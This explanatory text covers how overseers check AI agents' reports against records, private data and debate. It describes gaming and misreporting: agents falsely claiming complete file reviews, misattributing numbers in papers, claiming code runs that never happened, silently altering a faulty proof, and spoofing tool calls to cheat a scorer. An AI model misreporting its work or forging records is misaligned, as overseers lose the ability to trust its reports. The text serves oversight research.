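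Comparing reports with records by hand is slow, and language models are not yet a safe substitute. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, tried to automate the comparison for 5,851 coding sessions from real projects. Simple rules checked many of the claims that named a file or a command, and a language model judged just over half of all claims. A human reader checked 99 of the model's verdicts and found 63 of the claims unsupported, but the model had accepted 37 of those 63. The model and the reader agreed on 55 of the 99 claims, compared with about 45 expected by chance. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion about how often the reports were false.

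The reports mentioned about one in eleven of the agent's actions, and the proportion was no different in sessions that later needed human correction. An overseer therefore also has to start from the record and check what the report omits, beginning with the actions that could do the most harm. Of the 355,942 actions in these sessions, 1,148 matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. That is about one for every five sessions, so a person could look at each. The agent's stated plan can't replace the record, because the further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work.

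### Reviews that agents did not finish

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, September 2026) applied this comparison to agents' claims about how much of a set of files they had read. Its test suite, OverclaimBench, has five scenarios. Agents audit the security of a billing service (100 files), review the configuration of a cloud system (100 files), decide whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files), check a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files), or plan a software team's next few weeks from its backlog (519 files). In each, the agent writes a one-page brief and explains how it scoped its review. The instructions put no pressure on it to exaggerate. The eight proprietary models also had room for all the files, since even the largest set would have filled only 76 percent of the smallest of their context windows,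 the amount of text a model can take in at once.

A file counts as read if a tool returned at least one line found only in that file, either to the agent or to a subagent (a helper that the agent starts and directs). Seeing the file's name in a list does not count. The test is generous, since one line out of a thousand is enough. In 17.8 percent of the runs that passed it for every file, the agent and its subagents had seen less than half of the lines.

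Twelve models attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three involving code. In 774 of the 1,140 runs, or 67.9 percent, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. For each of these runs, another model compared the agent's final report with the list of unread files and decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, failed to mention it, or falsely claimed a complete review. The last two outcomes, which Smyth and colleagues call misleading, made up 80.4 percent of the 774 runs.

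| Model | Runs | Read every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Falsely claimed a complete review | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 100 | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |
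| GPT-5.6-terra | 100 | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 100 | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |
| All | 1,140 | 366 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 80% |

The judging model was fairly consistent. The researchers had it judge each incomplete run eight times, and it gave the same verdict every time for 91 percent of the runs. Most disagreements were over whether an agent had stated that its review was complete or only left that impression.

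In one extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Omissions are harder to catch than false claims. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file does not show the agent its contents. A claim-by-claim check would label the agent's statement as supported, so the overseer also has to check whether the agent reviewed the files, as she had asked.

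Someone who has only the report needs to know how often a claim of a complete review is true. Agents made that claim falsely in 409 runs, and they read something from every file in only 366 runs. Even if they claimed a complete review in all 366, fewer than half of such claims were true.

Smyth and colleagues also planted between one and four defects in each scenario, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of the defects, compared with 32.4 percent for runs that had read from every file. Runs that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8 percent, partly because many of them were proof reviews, where the defects were hardest to find. Agents reported 83.2 percent of defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and 1.8 percent when they had not, so they missed defects mainly because of what they hadn't read, not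 because they made a false claim. The false claim does harm because it removes the reader's reason to look again.

Even a complete record of what an agent read does not show that the agent checked it. When the researchers gave a model a single defective proof and asked it to sign off on the proof, it sometimes restated the faulty step in its correct form, without mentioning the change, and certified the proof. In those reports, it also wrote that it had checked the argument line by line.

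Requiring agents to split the reading among subagents helps, but it does not make them more candid. In another 1,200 runs with six of the models, this requirement cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 in 600 to 195 in 600. The share of incomplete reviews that were reported misleadingly rose from 80.7 to 93.8 percent. An overseer who receives all 600 reports is still better off, because the number of misleading ones falls from about 276 to 183.

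These rates come from demanding reviews and should not be applied to agents' work in general. The researchers developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and they made the file collections large and tangled partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

Developers now look for the same fault before releasing a model. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards, which report a model's safety tests, score the Claude 5 models on "false completion claims", and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours of GPT-5.6 in coding work. They also note that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 acknowledges that the model can pass on its subagents' claims without verifying them. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's blog, gives figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5. When asked to summarise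 a coding session with failed tests and unfinished features, the older Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2 percent of the time, and Fable 5 did so 4.6 percent of the time.

Yet Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of its 100 runs on OverclaimBench. One possible reason is that the transcript shows a failed test, which the model only has to repeat, but contains nothing to remind the model that it left a file unopened. A low rate of one kind of false report is therefore weak evidence of a low rate of another. Newer models are also not always more honest, since Anthropic found the newer Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

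### What developers notice

Evidence from everyday use depends on someone noticing the false report. Tang, Chen and colleagues (*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, 2026) searched 20,574 coding sessions for points where a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. A language model extracted 16,118 such episodes, and 93 percent of the 200 checked by hand were genuine. In 22.58 percent of the episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by saying that a feature worked or an upload had succeeded when the developer's next message showed otherwise. More than a quarter of the sessions come from the collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used, so the two studies overlap.

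That percentage is a share of complaints, not sessions. It amounts to about 3,600 episodes, or an average of one for every five or six sessions, though some sessions contained several. Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers complained less often overall, but a growing share of their complaints were about misreporting.

The count leaves out every false report that a developer believed, probably including some of the worst. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users about the ways agents mishandle delegated work, including by misrepresenting what they did. The users rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice.

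### Real numbers from the wrong run

When an agent's report is a scientific paper, the overseer has to check its numbers against the record, as well as its account of what the agent did. In October 2026, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues published *Beyond fabrication*, a re-analysis of the results of *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine AI research agents each tried to write follow-up papers to the same 15 published studies. A language model had compared each of the 135 submissions with the agent's code, logs and result files, and 21 passed this integrity check. The pass rate depends on which model is the judge, since in a sample of 30 submissions a second model passed 12 and the original judge passed six.

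The judge seldom recorded open cheating, though commentators tend to describe such failures as fabrication. The judge found results written directly into the code in 1 percent of the relevant checks, and disagreements between the paper and the code in 52 percent. In one typical case, a paper reported 400 rounds of training, but the log showed 320.

The researchers then traced individual numbers by hand. Of 211 reported results, 158 came from the experiment and measurement that the paper described. Another 47 were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment or measurement, and six had no source there. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, the researchers estimated that about four in five unsupported numbers were misattributed. One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but that figure came from a baseline run. Another reported an overhead multiplier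 of 1.57, which matched only a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. Even the six numbers without a source may not have been invented, since an agent can calculate a value without saving it or quote one from earlier literature.

The simplest automatic check searches the agent's files for each reported number. It accepted 87 percent of the unsupported numbers in one of the study's samples and 95 percent in the other. A misattributed number is in the files by definition, so the search will find it. Invented numbers can also pass, because research agents save so many values. If the files hold 5,000 unrelated results spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that none of them rounds to an invented value such as 0.437 is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7 percent. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of reported numbers to produce values that were certainly wrong, 88 percent still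 matched a number in the files.

Their own checker also compares the words around the number. Let C be the set of meaningful words near the number in the paper, and E the set of words that label a matching entry in the files, such as its column heading and file name. The score is

|C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|).

If C has eight words, E has four and they share three, there are nine different words between them and the score is 3 / (3 × 2.83), or 0.35. An entry with 13 words, only one of them shared, scores 1 / (4.47 × 2.83), or 0.08. The checker requires a score of at least 0.12. It then repeats the calculation for up to ten false values close to the reported one, and certifies the reported value only if it scores higher than all of them. This second test guards against coincidental matches in files full of similar results.

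The checker certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and the human readers had traced 78 of those to the right source. They had also traced 80 of the 126 numbers that it did not certify. In this sample, a certificate raised the chance that a number was sound from 75 to 92 percent, while the lack of one lowered it only to 63 percent. Anyone who treated "not verified" as "false" would reject 80 sound numbers to catch 46 bad ones. The checker often failed to certify a sound number because the sentence around it reported several results at once, or because another entry in the files scored higher.

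A language model given the same evidence accepted 95 percent of the sound numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the checker. The two methods work better together. Among the claims that the researchers had not used for tuning, both methods accepted the same 52 numbers, and 51 of those were sound. An overseer could accept the numbers that both methods accept and have a person check the rest, starting with those that both reject. A certificate shows only where a number came from, and the experiment behind it may still be badly designed. Having software copy each value from the result file into the paper, instead of letting the agent retype it, could prevent most of these errors.

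### When the record is missing, partial or written by the agent

Sometimes there is no record to compare with the agent's report. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published by the research organisation Transluce in April 2025, describes an early version of an OpenAI model that had no tool for running code. The model still told users that it had run code, and in some conversations it claimed to have done so on its own laptop. No log of those runs could exist, but the list of the model's tools was enough to refute the claim. If the model had been able to run code and the log had been lost, the same claim would have been plausible and very hard to check.

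Smyth and colleagues recount that OpenAI attributed o3's false claims to training in which graders rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled the reader in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews.

A missing entry is weaker evidence against a report when the record is incomplete. Suppose the chemist is 90 percent sure that her agent ran a calibration as it reported, but the log has lost a random fifth of its entries. If she finds no calibration in the log, the chance that the agent ran one is 0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1), or about 64 percent. With a complete log, it would be zero. Gaps can also make a true report look false. Some programs store subagents' work in separate files, which Smyth and colleagues had to collect before they could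 measure anything. In one run, Fable 5 correctly reported that seven subagents had read all 519 planning documents, but the main agent's log alone would not have supported the claim.

If the agent writes the log itself, comparing the log with the report tests only whether the agent is consistent. An agent that expects the comparison may also try to forge the record. In an incident METR investigated, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of spoofed tool calls, which are entries that imitate actions the agent never took. Tamper-evident logging does not protect against entries that were false when they were written.

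Without a trustworthy log, the chemist can still examine what the work should have left behind. She can rerun the quality checks and compare the hashes of the raw files. But reading a file changes nothing, so she could test the claim that the agent read all 40 spectra only if she had prepared beforehand, for instance by planting an obvious error in one of them. If she thinks the agent was equally likely to read or skip that spectrum, she can estimate what its response shows by using the rates in OverclaimBench, where agents reported 83.2 percent of the errors they had seen and 1.8 percent of the others. The chance that the agent read the file rises to 98 percent if it reports the planted error and falls to about 15 percent if it does not.

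## Checking claims about private data

The chemist is allowed to open any file in her laboratory, but other overseers are not allowed to read the medical records, trade secrets or classified designs behind the claims they judge. Suppose an AI system in a hospital analyzes 40,000 patient records and reports that a new drug halves readmissions. Of the 20,000 patients who took the drug, 1,500 (7.5 percent) were readmitted within 30 days, compared with 3,000 (15 percent) of the 20,000 who did not. A regulator has to decide, without reading the records, whether to rely on this claim.

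The regulator can find out whether the counts are right, but even correct counts would not show that the drug caused the difference, because doctors may have given it to healthier patients. The two sides should agree on the program that produces the counts before anyone runs it. Otherwise, an AI system that can choose between 30, 60 and 90 days, with or without patients over 80, has six results to pick from and may report the most impressive.

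### A trusted examiner

The simplest arrangement is to give one outsider access to the records. The hospital copies them to a computer with no outside connection. An examiner whom both sides accept reads the agreed program, runs it there and compares the output with the AI system's report. A second person makes sure the output contains nothing confidential before it leaves the room. The regulator receives two percentages and the examiner's signature.

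The regulator has to trust the examiner's honesty and competence, and the hospital has to trust the examiner with every record. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) observe that audits of AI systems still rely on contracts and manual processes, and they list data theft by participants among the risks. The main cost is skilled labour, perhaps several weeks of it. But an examiner can notice things that nobody wrote the program to check for, such as 300 discharges dated the same Sunday, and ask a ward clerk about them.

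Approved results can also reveal private data. Suppose the examiner reports 1,500 readmissions among 20,000 patients, and a week later, after one patient has withdrawn consent, reports 1,499 among 19,999. Anyone who knows who withdrew now knows that this patient was readmitted. Any arrangement that releases exact results has this problem, so the two sides should limit the number of results or round them.

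### Attested hardware

A machine can do the examiner's job. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, which keeps a program and its data encrypted in memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter them. The hospital and the regulator agree on a program and publish its hash. When the machine loads the program, the chip computes the program's hash and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for, producing a statement called an attestation. The hospital checks the attestation, then encrypts the records so that only the running program can decrypt them. The program counts the readmissions, and the chip signs a second statement that links the hash of the program, the hash of the records and the result.

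Schnabl and colleagues built such a system for a case in which an AI developer will not show its model and an auditor will not show the test questions. The regulator has to trust the chip's manufacturer and to have read the program carefully, because an AI system that wrote the program could hide a patient's diagnosis in the seventh decimal place of a percentage. Attestation shows that genuine hardware is running the agreed software, but Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that someone with physical access to the machine may be able to defeat the protection. The regulator must therefore also trust whoever houses the machine, so the hospital would be a poor place to keep it.

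The overhead of attested hardware has become small. In the trial by Schnabl and colleagues, which used ordinary processors, a language model cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments) inside the protected environment and $2.61 outside it. The same model cost $0.12 on a graphics processor, which their environment did not support. Newer graphics processors have the protection built in. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and Copik (2025) measured a 4 to 8 percent loss in speed on NVIDIA's H100. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that the later B200 lost 1 to 3 percent when running a model and 10 to 13 percent when training one, though a poor configuration could cause a loss of 30 to 40 percent. They work for a company named Confidential.ai, and they did not test whether the protection is secure.

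### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Here the statement would be that 40,000 records match a published hash and that the agreed program, run on those records, gives 1,500 and 3,000. The hospital commits to the records by publishing the hash. It then runs the program and translates each step into equations that hold only if it carried out the step correctly. The regulator can use cryptography to check the equations without seeing the numbers in them.

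*PoneglyphDB* (2024), which describes a system for proving the answers to database queries, shows what these equations look like. To count readmissions in each group, the hospital sorts the table so that the patients who took the drug are together, then keeps a running total. It has to prove that the sorted table contains the same entries as the original. Once the hospital has fixed both tables, the procedure generates a random number α. The hospital adds α to every entry in each table and multiplies the results. Suppose a column reads 1, 3, 2, 1 before sorting and 1, 1, 2, 3 afterwards. With α = 5, both products are 2,016. If the hospital had changed the 3 to a 2, the second product would be 1,764.

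For two different lists of 40,000 entries, at most 39,999 values of α make the products equal, and such systems typically draw α from about 10^76 possibilities. By the formulas in *PoneglyphDB*, sorting and grouping take roughly 13 equations per row, or about half a million for the hospital's table.

The regulator no longer has to trust an examiner or a chip. It still has to trust the cryptography and the software that turned the program into equations, since an error there could let a false result through. The regulator learns only the result and the size of the table.

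The proofs can be slow to produce. *CoSMeTIC* (Shahid, Ramanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for clinical studies that also lets each patient check whether a study used their record. For a statistical comparison of two groups of 12 patients, preparing the calculation took about 48 minutes on a machine with 16 processor cores. If the time grew in proportion to the number of patients, preparing it for 40,000 patients would take about eight weeks.

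The proof takes even more computation if the program includes an AI model. Suppose the hospital's table does not record why patients came back, and a language model was used to infer the reason from each patient's discharge letter. A complete proof must then cover the model's arithmetic, which can require billions of multiplications per token.

Until recently, proofs of this kind were impractically slow for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), plus 23 days to prepare the commitments. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) took almost 25 seconds to prove one step of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves complete answers from GPT-2 at about 174 tokens a minute and from Google's Gemma 3 at 86, and checking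 a proof takes less than four seconds. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company Attestable reached 53 tokens a second in August 2026 with Gemma 4 31B (31 billion parameters) on one H100 GPU. The company had not then said which proof system it used, so outsiders could not work out how hard it would be to construct a false proof.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026), which describes a system for checking how a developer trained a model, reports the proving time closest to the hospital's case. Proving one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 512 tokens, about the length of a letter, took 130.6 seconds. At that rate, proving the verdicts on all 40,000 letters would take 60 days on one machine. But the hospital can commit to all 40,000 verdicts and then prove only 200 that the regulator picks at random, which would take a little over seven hours.

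Faster methods are available if the AI model is not secret. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an established system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with seven billion parameters. The paper's own protocol commits to the values inside the model in 5.8 milliseconds. It then reveals the values along a single path through the model, which exposes part of the model.

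A proof can also cover the work of an AI agent, including the replies from its tools. In *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026), proving one session of a coding assistant took 100 seconds, and checking the proof took 0.28 seconds. The proof prevents a provider from inventing a tool's reply, though a genuine reply can still be wrong.

| Arrangement | What the regulator must trust | Who sees the records | Present cost |
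|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted examiner | The examiner and whoever guards the room | The examiner | Perhaps weeks of skilled work |
| Attested hardware | The chip's maker, whoever houses the machine, and the agreed program | Nobody outside the hospital | 1 to 3 percent extra for running an AI model, if Asad and Grunseid are right |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and the software that writes the equations | Nobody outside the hospital | Seconds to check; for a large AI model, about two minutes per letter to produce in *zkLLMPoT* |

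### Confirming a warhead without seeing inside it

Before a state dismantles a nuclear warhead under a treaty, an inspector may need to confirm that the object in the container is a warhead without learning how it works. A computer could measure the object and show only a green or a red light, but the owner would have to be sure that the computer did not pass on the measurements, and the inspector would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston describe this problem in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012). They developed a test in which no instrument records the secret measurement, and published it in full as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014).

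The test compares the object with a reference warhead. The inspector might choose the reference from a deployed missile, because a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. A beam of neutrons passes through each object, and detectors behind it count the neutrons that get through. The counts would reveal the design, so the owner secretly preloads each detector with enough counts to bring the reference warhead's count up to an agreed total. If the total is 1,000 and the reference lets 400 neutrons through to one detector, the owner preloads 600. A genuine warhead then produces about 1,000 in every detector, which the inspector could have predicted without the test. A fake that lets 550 neutrons through to that detector produces 1,150, far outside the random variation of about 32.

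The owner could still cheat by preloading the detectors to suit the fake. To prevent this, the owner prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which set to use on the reference and which on the object. If one set suits the fake and the other the reference, the inspector's choice exposes the fraud half the time. A fraud would go undetected through five rounds once in 32 attempts. Cheating could also reveal the owner's secrets, because a mismatch leaves a pattern the inspector can see.

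Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the method with aluminium and steel cubes in place of warheads. Their detectors, tubes of gel in which neutrons leave bubbles, had no electronics to tamper with. The genuine arrangement of cubes passed, and three altered arrangements clearly failed. A fourth, with one steel cube replaced by aluminium, gave a result that a genuine item would produce about 1.3 percent of the time, so the inspector would have wanted to repeat the test. In twenty laboratory trials reported in Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025), *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, a related imaging system detected non-matching objects about as often as the model predicted.

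In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly real uranium objects absorb neutrons at an energy characteristic of uranium-235, relative to an energy where uranium has no such effect. The ratio was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium used as a fake, a difference of six standard deviations. In a real inspection, a sheet of uranium of undisclosed thickness in the beam would disguise the object's properties. The researchers replaced a computer with about 500 simple electronic parts, each large enough to examine. They have not yet tested plutonium or a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. No state has yet tried to verify another's dismantling of warheads under an arms-control agreement.

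A match shows only that the object resembles the reference warhead, so the inspector also needs a good reason to trust the reference.

### Opening 200 records

A proof about the hospital's committed records would be equally valid if the hospital had invented them all. The hospital has no equivalent of a warhead taken from a missile, so the regulator needs to compare some of the records with outside evidence. After the hospital has published its commitment and proof, a public random draw picks 200 of the 40,000 records, and the hospital shows these to an auditor. The auditor confirms that each record belongs to the commitment, then compares it with sources outside the hospital, such as the pharmacy, the insurer or the patient. The regulator sees no records, and the auditor sees those of one patient in 200.

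If the hospital forged 2 percent of the records and the auditor recognises any forgery, the chance that a sample of 200 misses them all is 0.98^200, or about 1.8 percent. A large fraud would need about that many forgeries. To make a useless drug look good with the fewest changes, the hospital would relabel readmitted patients who took the drug as people who never took it. Relabelling about 845 patients, or 2.1 percent, could turn equal readmission rates of 11.25 percent into the reported 7.5 and 15 percent. The chance that the sample misses all 845 is 1.4 percent. The sample would be more likely to miss a smaller forgery that exaggerated a real benefit.

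Records that were false from the start can pass all of these checks. Suppose the drug does nothing, but the wards that used it recorded 1,500 returning patients as "under observation" instead of readmitted. The insurer's bills repeat the hospital's coding, so the opened records match both the commitment and the bills. About seven of these patients would probably be in the sample, but the auditor would discover the error only by asking them whether they had gone back to hospital. Shahid and colleagues' guarantees also assume that somebody has already authenticated the database of health records.

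The hospital could also leave records out before it commits. Suppose 21,500 patients took the drug and the hospital dropped 1,500 of those who were readmitted. The proof would still be valid, and an auditor who opened all 40,000 remaining records would find only genuine ones. With the missing patients included, the drug group's readmission rate would have been 3,000 out of 21,500, or about 14 percent, barely better than the 15 percent without the drug.

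To find the gap, the regulator needs a list kept by someone other than the hospital. If the pharmacy supplied the drug to 21,500 patients, its total will not match the hospital's. If the pharmacy's total is unreliable, the auditor can pick 200 names from its list and ask the hospital to prove that each is among the committed records. CoSMeTIC provides this kind of proof. The chance that all 200 would be present is less than one in a million. But the method works only if the pharmacy's list does not omit the same patients.

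Developers of AI models could exploit the same weakness. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose that developers commit to their data and calculations during training and later prove randomly chosen steps. They expect this to add less than 10 percent to the developer's training costs, whereas an earlier estimate for zero-knowledge proofs put the overhead at about 500,000 times. But they warn that a developer could publish consistent commitments to calculations it never carried out, so they want an auditor to install a device that records the traffic between the developer's machines during training. A hospital could similarly send an outside service a hash of its records every night, before anyone knows which patients the hospital might want to leave out.

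## How debate settles a claim, and why it needs evidence that can be shown

The regulator opens 200 records at random because she does not know where a forgery might be. Debate relies on the idea that a second AI system, rewarded for exposing the hospital's system, could read all 40,000 records and might be able to point her to the one she should open.

### The rules of the game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a debate game as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge unaided. Two systems, usually named Alice and Bob, receive the same question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge then decides which of them said the most useful true things. Only one can win, but they may give the same answer, and neither is assigned to defend a false one.

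Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge sees one line of argument rather than a full comparison of the two places, and it ends when a debater has nothing left to say that could change her mind. If both debaters chose the strongest points they could find, that line is also evidence about the arguments they left out. Alice may not switch to Hawaii halfway through, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska and she has to defend the answer she gave.

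The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a system trained on many such games does best by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as a hypothesis that researchers would have to test separately for each kind of question.

### Counting primes by halves

Their clearest example is about counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes between 1 and 16, when there are six. The judge cannot count them, but she can add and can test whether a single number is prime. She asks Alice to split the total between the two halves of the range. If the total is false and the halves add up to it, the count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then has to split that half in the same way.

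| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 | 4 + 3 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 | The judge finds that 15 = 3 × 5 |

Doubling the range adds only one round, so a dispute over the primes below 2^100, a range of about 10^30 numbers, takes 100 rounds. The judge still tests one number at the end. If Alice gives the correct total at the start, Bob has no winning reply.

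Irving and colleagues generalise the example with a theorem. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The judge also has very little to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a calculation made of simple logical steps. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one that does not follow from its inputs. If there are a million steps, the judge reads about 20 bits to learn which step Bob chose and three more to check it.

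The same halving would also narrow a dispute in the chemist's laboratory. Suppose the AI system ran 16 samples on Tuesday, and Alice says that seven of them glowed while Bob says six. After four rounds of debate, they disagree only about sample 15. The judge of the prime numbers could test the number 15 at any time, but sample 15 dissolved on Tuesday, so the chemist has no way to tell who is right.

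### If nobody can show the coin

Irving and colleagues write that debaters may show the judge small parts of something too large for her to take in, such as an enormous photograph of the sky, but that debate works only if they cannot fake those parts. This condition fails for events that cannot be checked again. For example, two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin.

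Better debaters would not help. Suppose Alice always argues that a coin landed heads and Bob that it landed tails, and whichever of them is lying says what an honest debater would have said in the same position. The judge then hears the same debate however the coin landed. If she decides for heads with probability p, she is right with probability p when the coin shows heads and 1 − p when it shows tails. For a fair coin, she is right half the time on average, whatever p is.

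The 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues contains a general form of this limit. If the right answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge must be able to read any of those bits, though in a given debate she may read only a few. If she could never read a particular bit, changing it would change the right answer but not the result of a perfectly played debate. The unrevealed coin is a one-bit input that the judge cannot read.

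The chemist may be worse off than the judge of the coin, because both debaters in that case saw how the coin landed, while only the laboratory's AI system observed the glow. If Bob is an unrelated system, he knows nothing about the glow that he could use to contradict Alice. If he is a copy of the laboratory's system with the same memory, he may know that Alice is lying, but the chemist cannot tell which of them to believe.

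It is unclear how often real disputes are of this kind. The theory of debate usually assumes that an AI system's advantage over its judge is computing power. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that the advantage is more likely to be facts about the world that the system has learned and people have not. They think even a superhuman system is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of the problems the theory covers. If they are right, more disputes will end at a fact the judge has to look up rather than a calculation she can check herself.

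### Why the threat of showing evidence is often enough

Evidence that debaters could show may settle a dispute even if they never show it. Irving and colleagues built a website for a game in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge does not see. The debaters can say anything, and they can draw rectangles on a blank image that the judge sees. Each may also reveal one pixel of the photograph, and cannot lie about it.

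In the example, the animal is a cat. Alice marks a small rectangle and says its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob cannot admit that, so he says the picture shows a dog playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also make the top or bottom of another, thin rectangle green. Each lie forces Bob to make another claim about the picture, until the two disagree about one pixel and he has no plausible answer. Alice then reveals that pixel and wins.

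Most of the statements are settled without revealing a pixel. If Alice says that a pixel is green and Bob knows it is not, he can win at once by revealing it, so by leaving it hidden he admits that she is right. One pixel can therefore support a long series of claims. Irving and colleagues played the game and found lying extremely difficult once the players knew how to play, but they ran no formal test. Their one measured experiment used programs instead of people. In it, debate over six pixels of a handwritten digit raised a weak judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

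Suppose somebody deletes the photograph after the debaters have seen it. Alice still says the green patch is an eye, and Bob still says it is grass. Bob no longer has any pixels to reveal, so the judge can't treat his failure to reveal one as a concession and has only the debaters' conflicting claims to go on.

The threat of exposure can deter lying even if the evidence might be lost. Suppose a persuasive liar would win 70 percent of debates when neither side can show evidence, but would lose whenever the evidence has survived. If both debaters tell the truth, each wins half the time. If the evidence survives with probability s, the liar wins with probability 0.7 × (1 − s), which is less than one half once s is above about 29 percent. This assumes the liar must choose a story before learning whether the evidence survived. A liar that has seen the sample dissolve and knows there is no raw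 file can expect to win 70 percent of the time.

### Putting a disputed step to the oracle

The PSPACE theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real system has. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed a version of debate in which an honest debater does little more work than solving the problem requires, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. Alice writes out her whole solution in steps that a person could check, Bob points to a step, and the judge checks only that one. If the step depends on something outside the calculation, the judge consults the oracle, which may again be a human rater or a sensor.

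In one example, an AI system reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to leave out any study with a clear flaw in its methods. Because people will disagree about some studies, Alice states the probability that a rater would find a flaw in a particular study, for instance 0.75. If Bob objects, the judge asks a number of raters and compares the share who find a flaw with 0.75.

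The paper specifies how many answers the judge needs. It measures the sensitivity of the whole calculation by a number K: if no probability in the oracle's answers changes by more than some small amount, the probability of the final result changes by less than K times that amount. It sets d to 150K, rounded up, and has the judge draw

r = 192 d² log 100

independent samples of the disputed step. If K is 1, as when the calculation simply passes on one answer from the oracle, then d is 150. With the natural logarithm, r is about 19.9 million. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* repeats the same constants in 2026.

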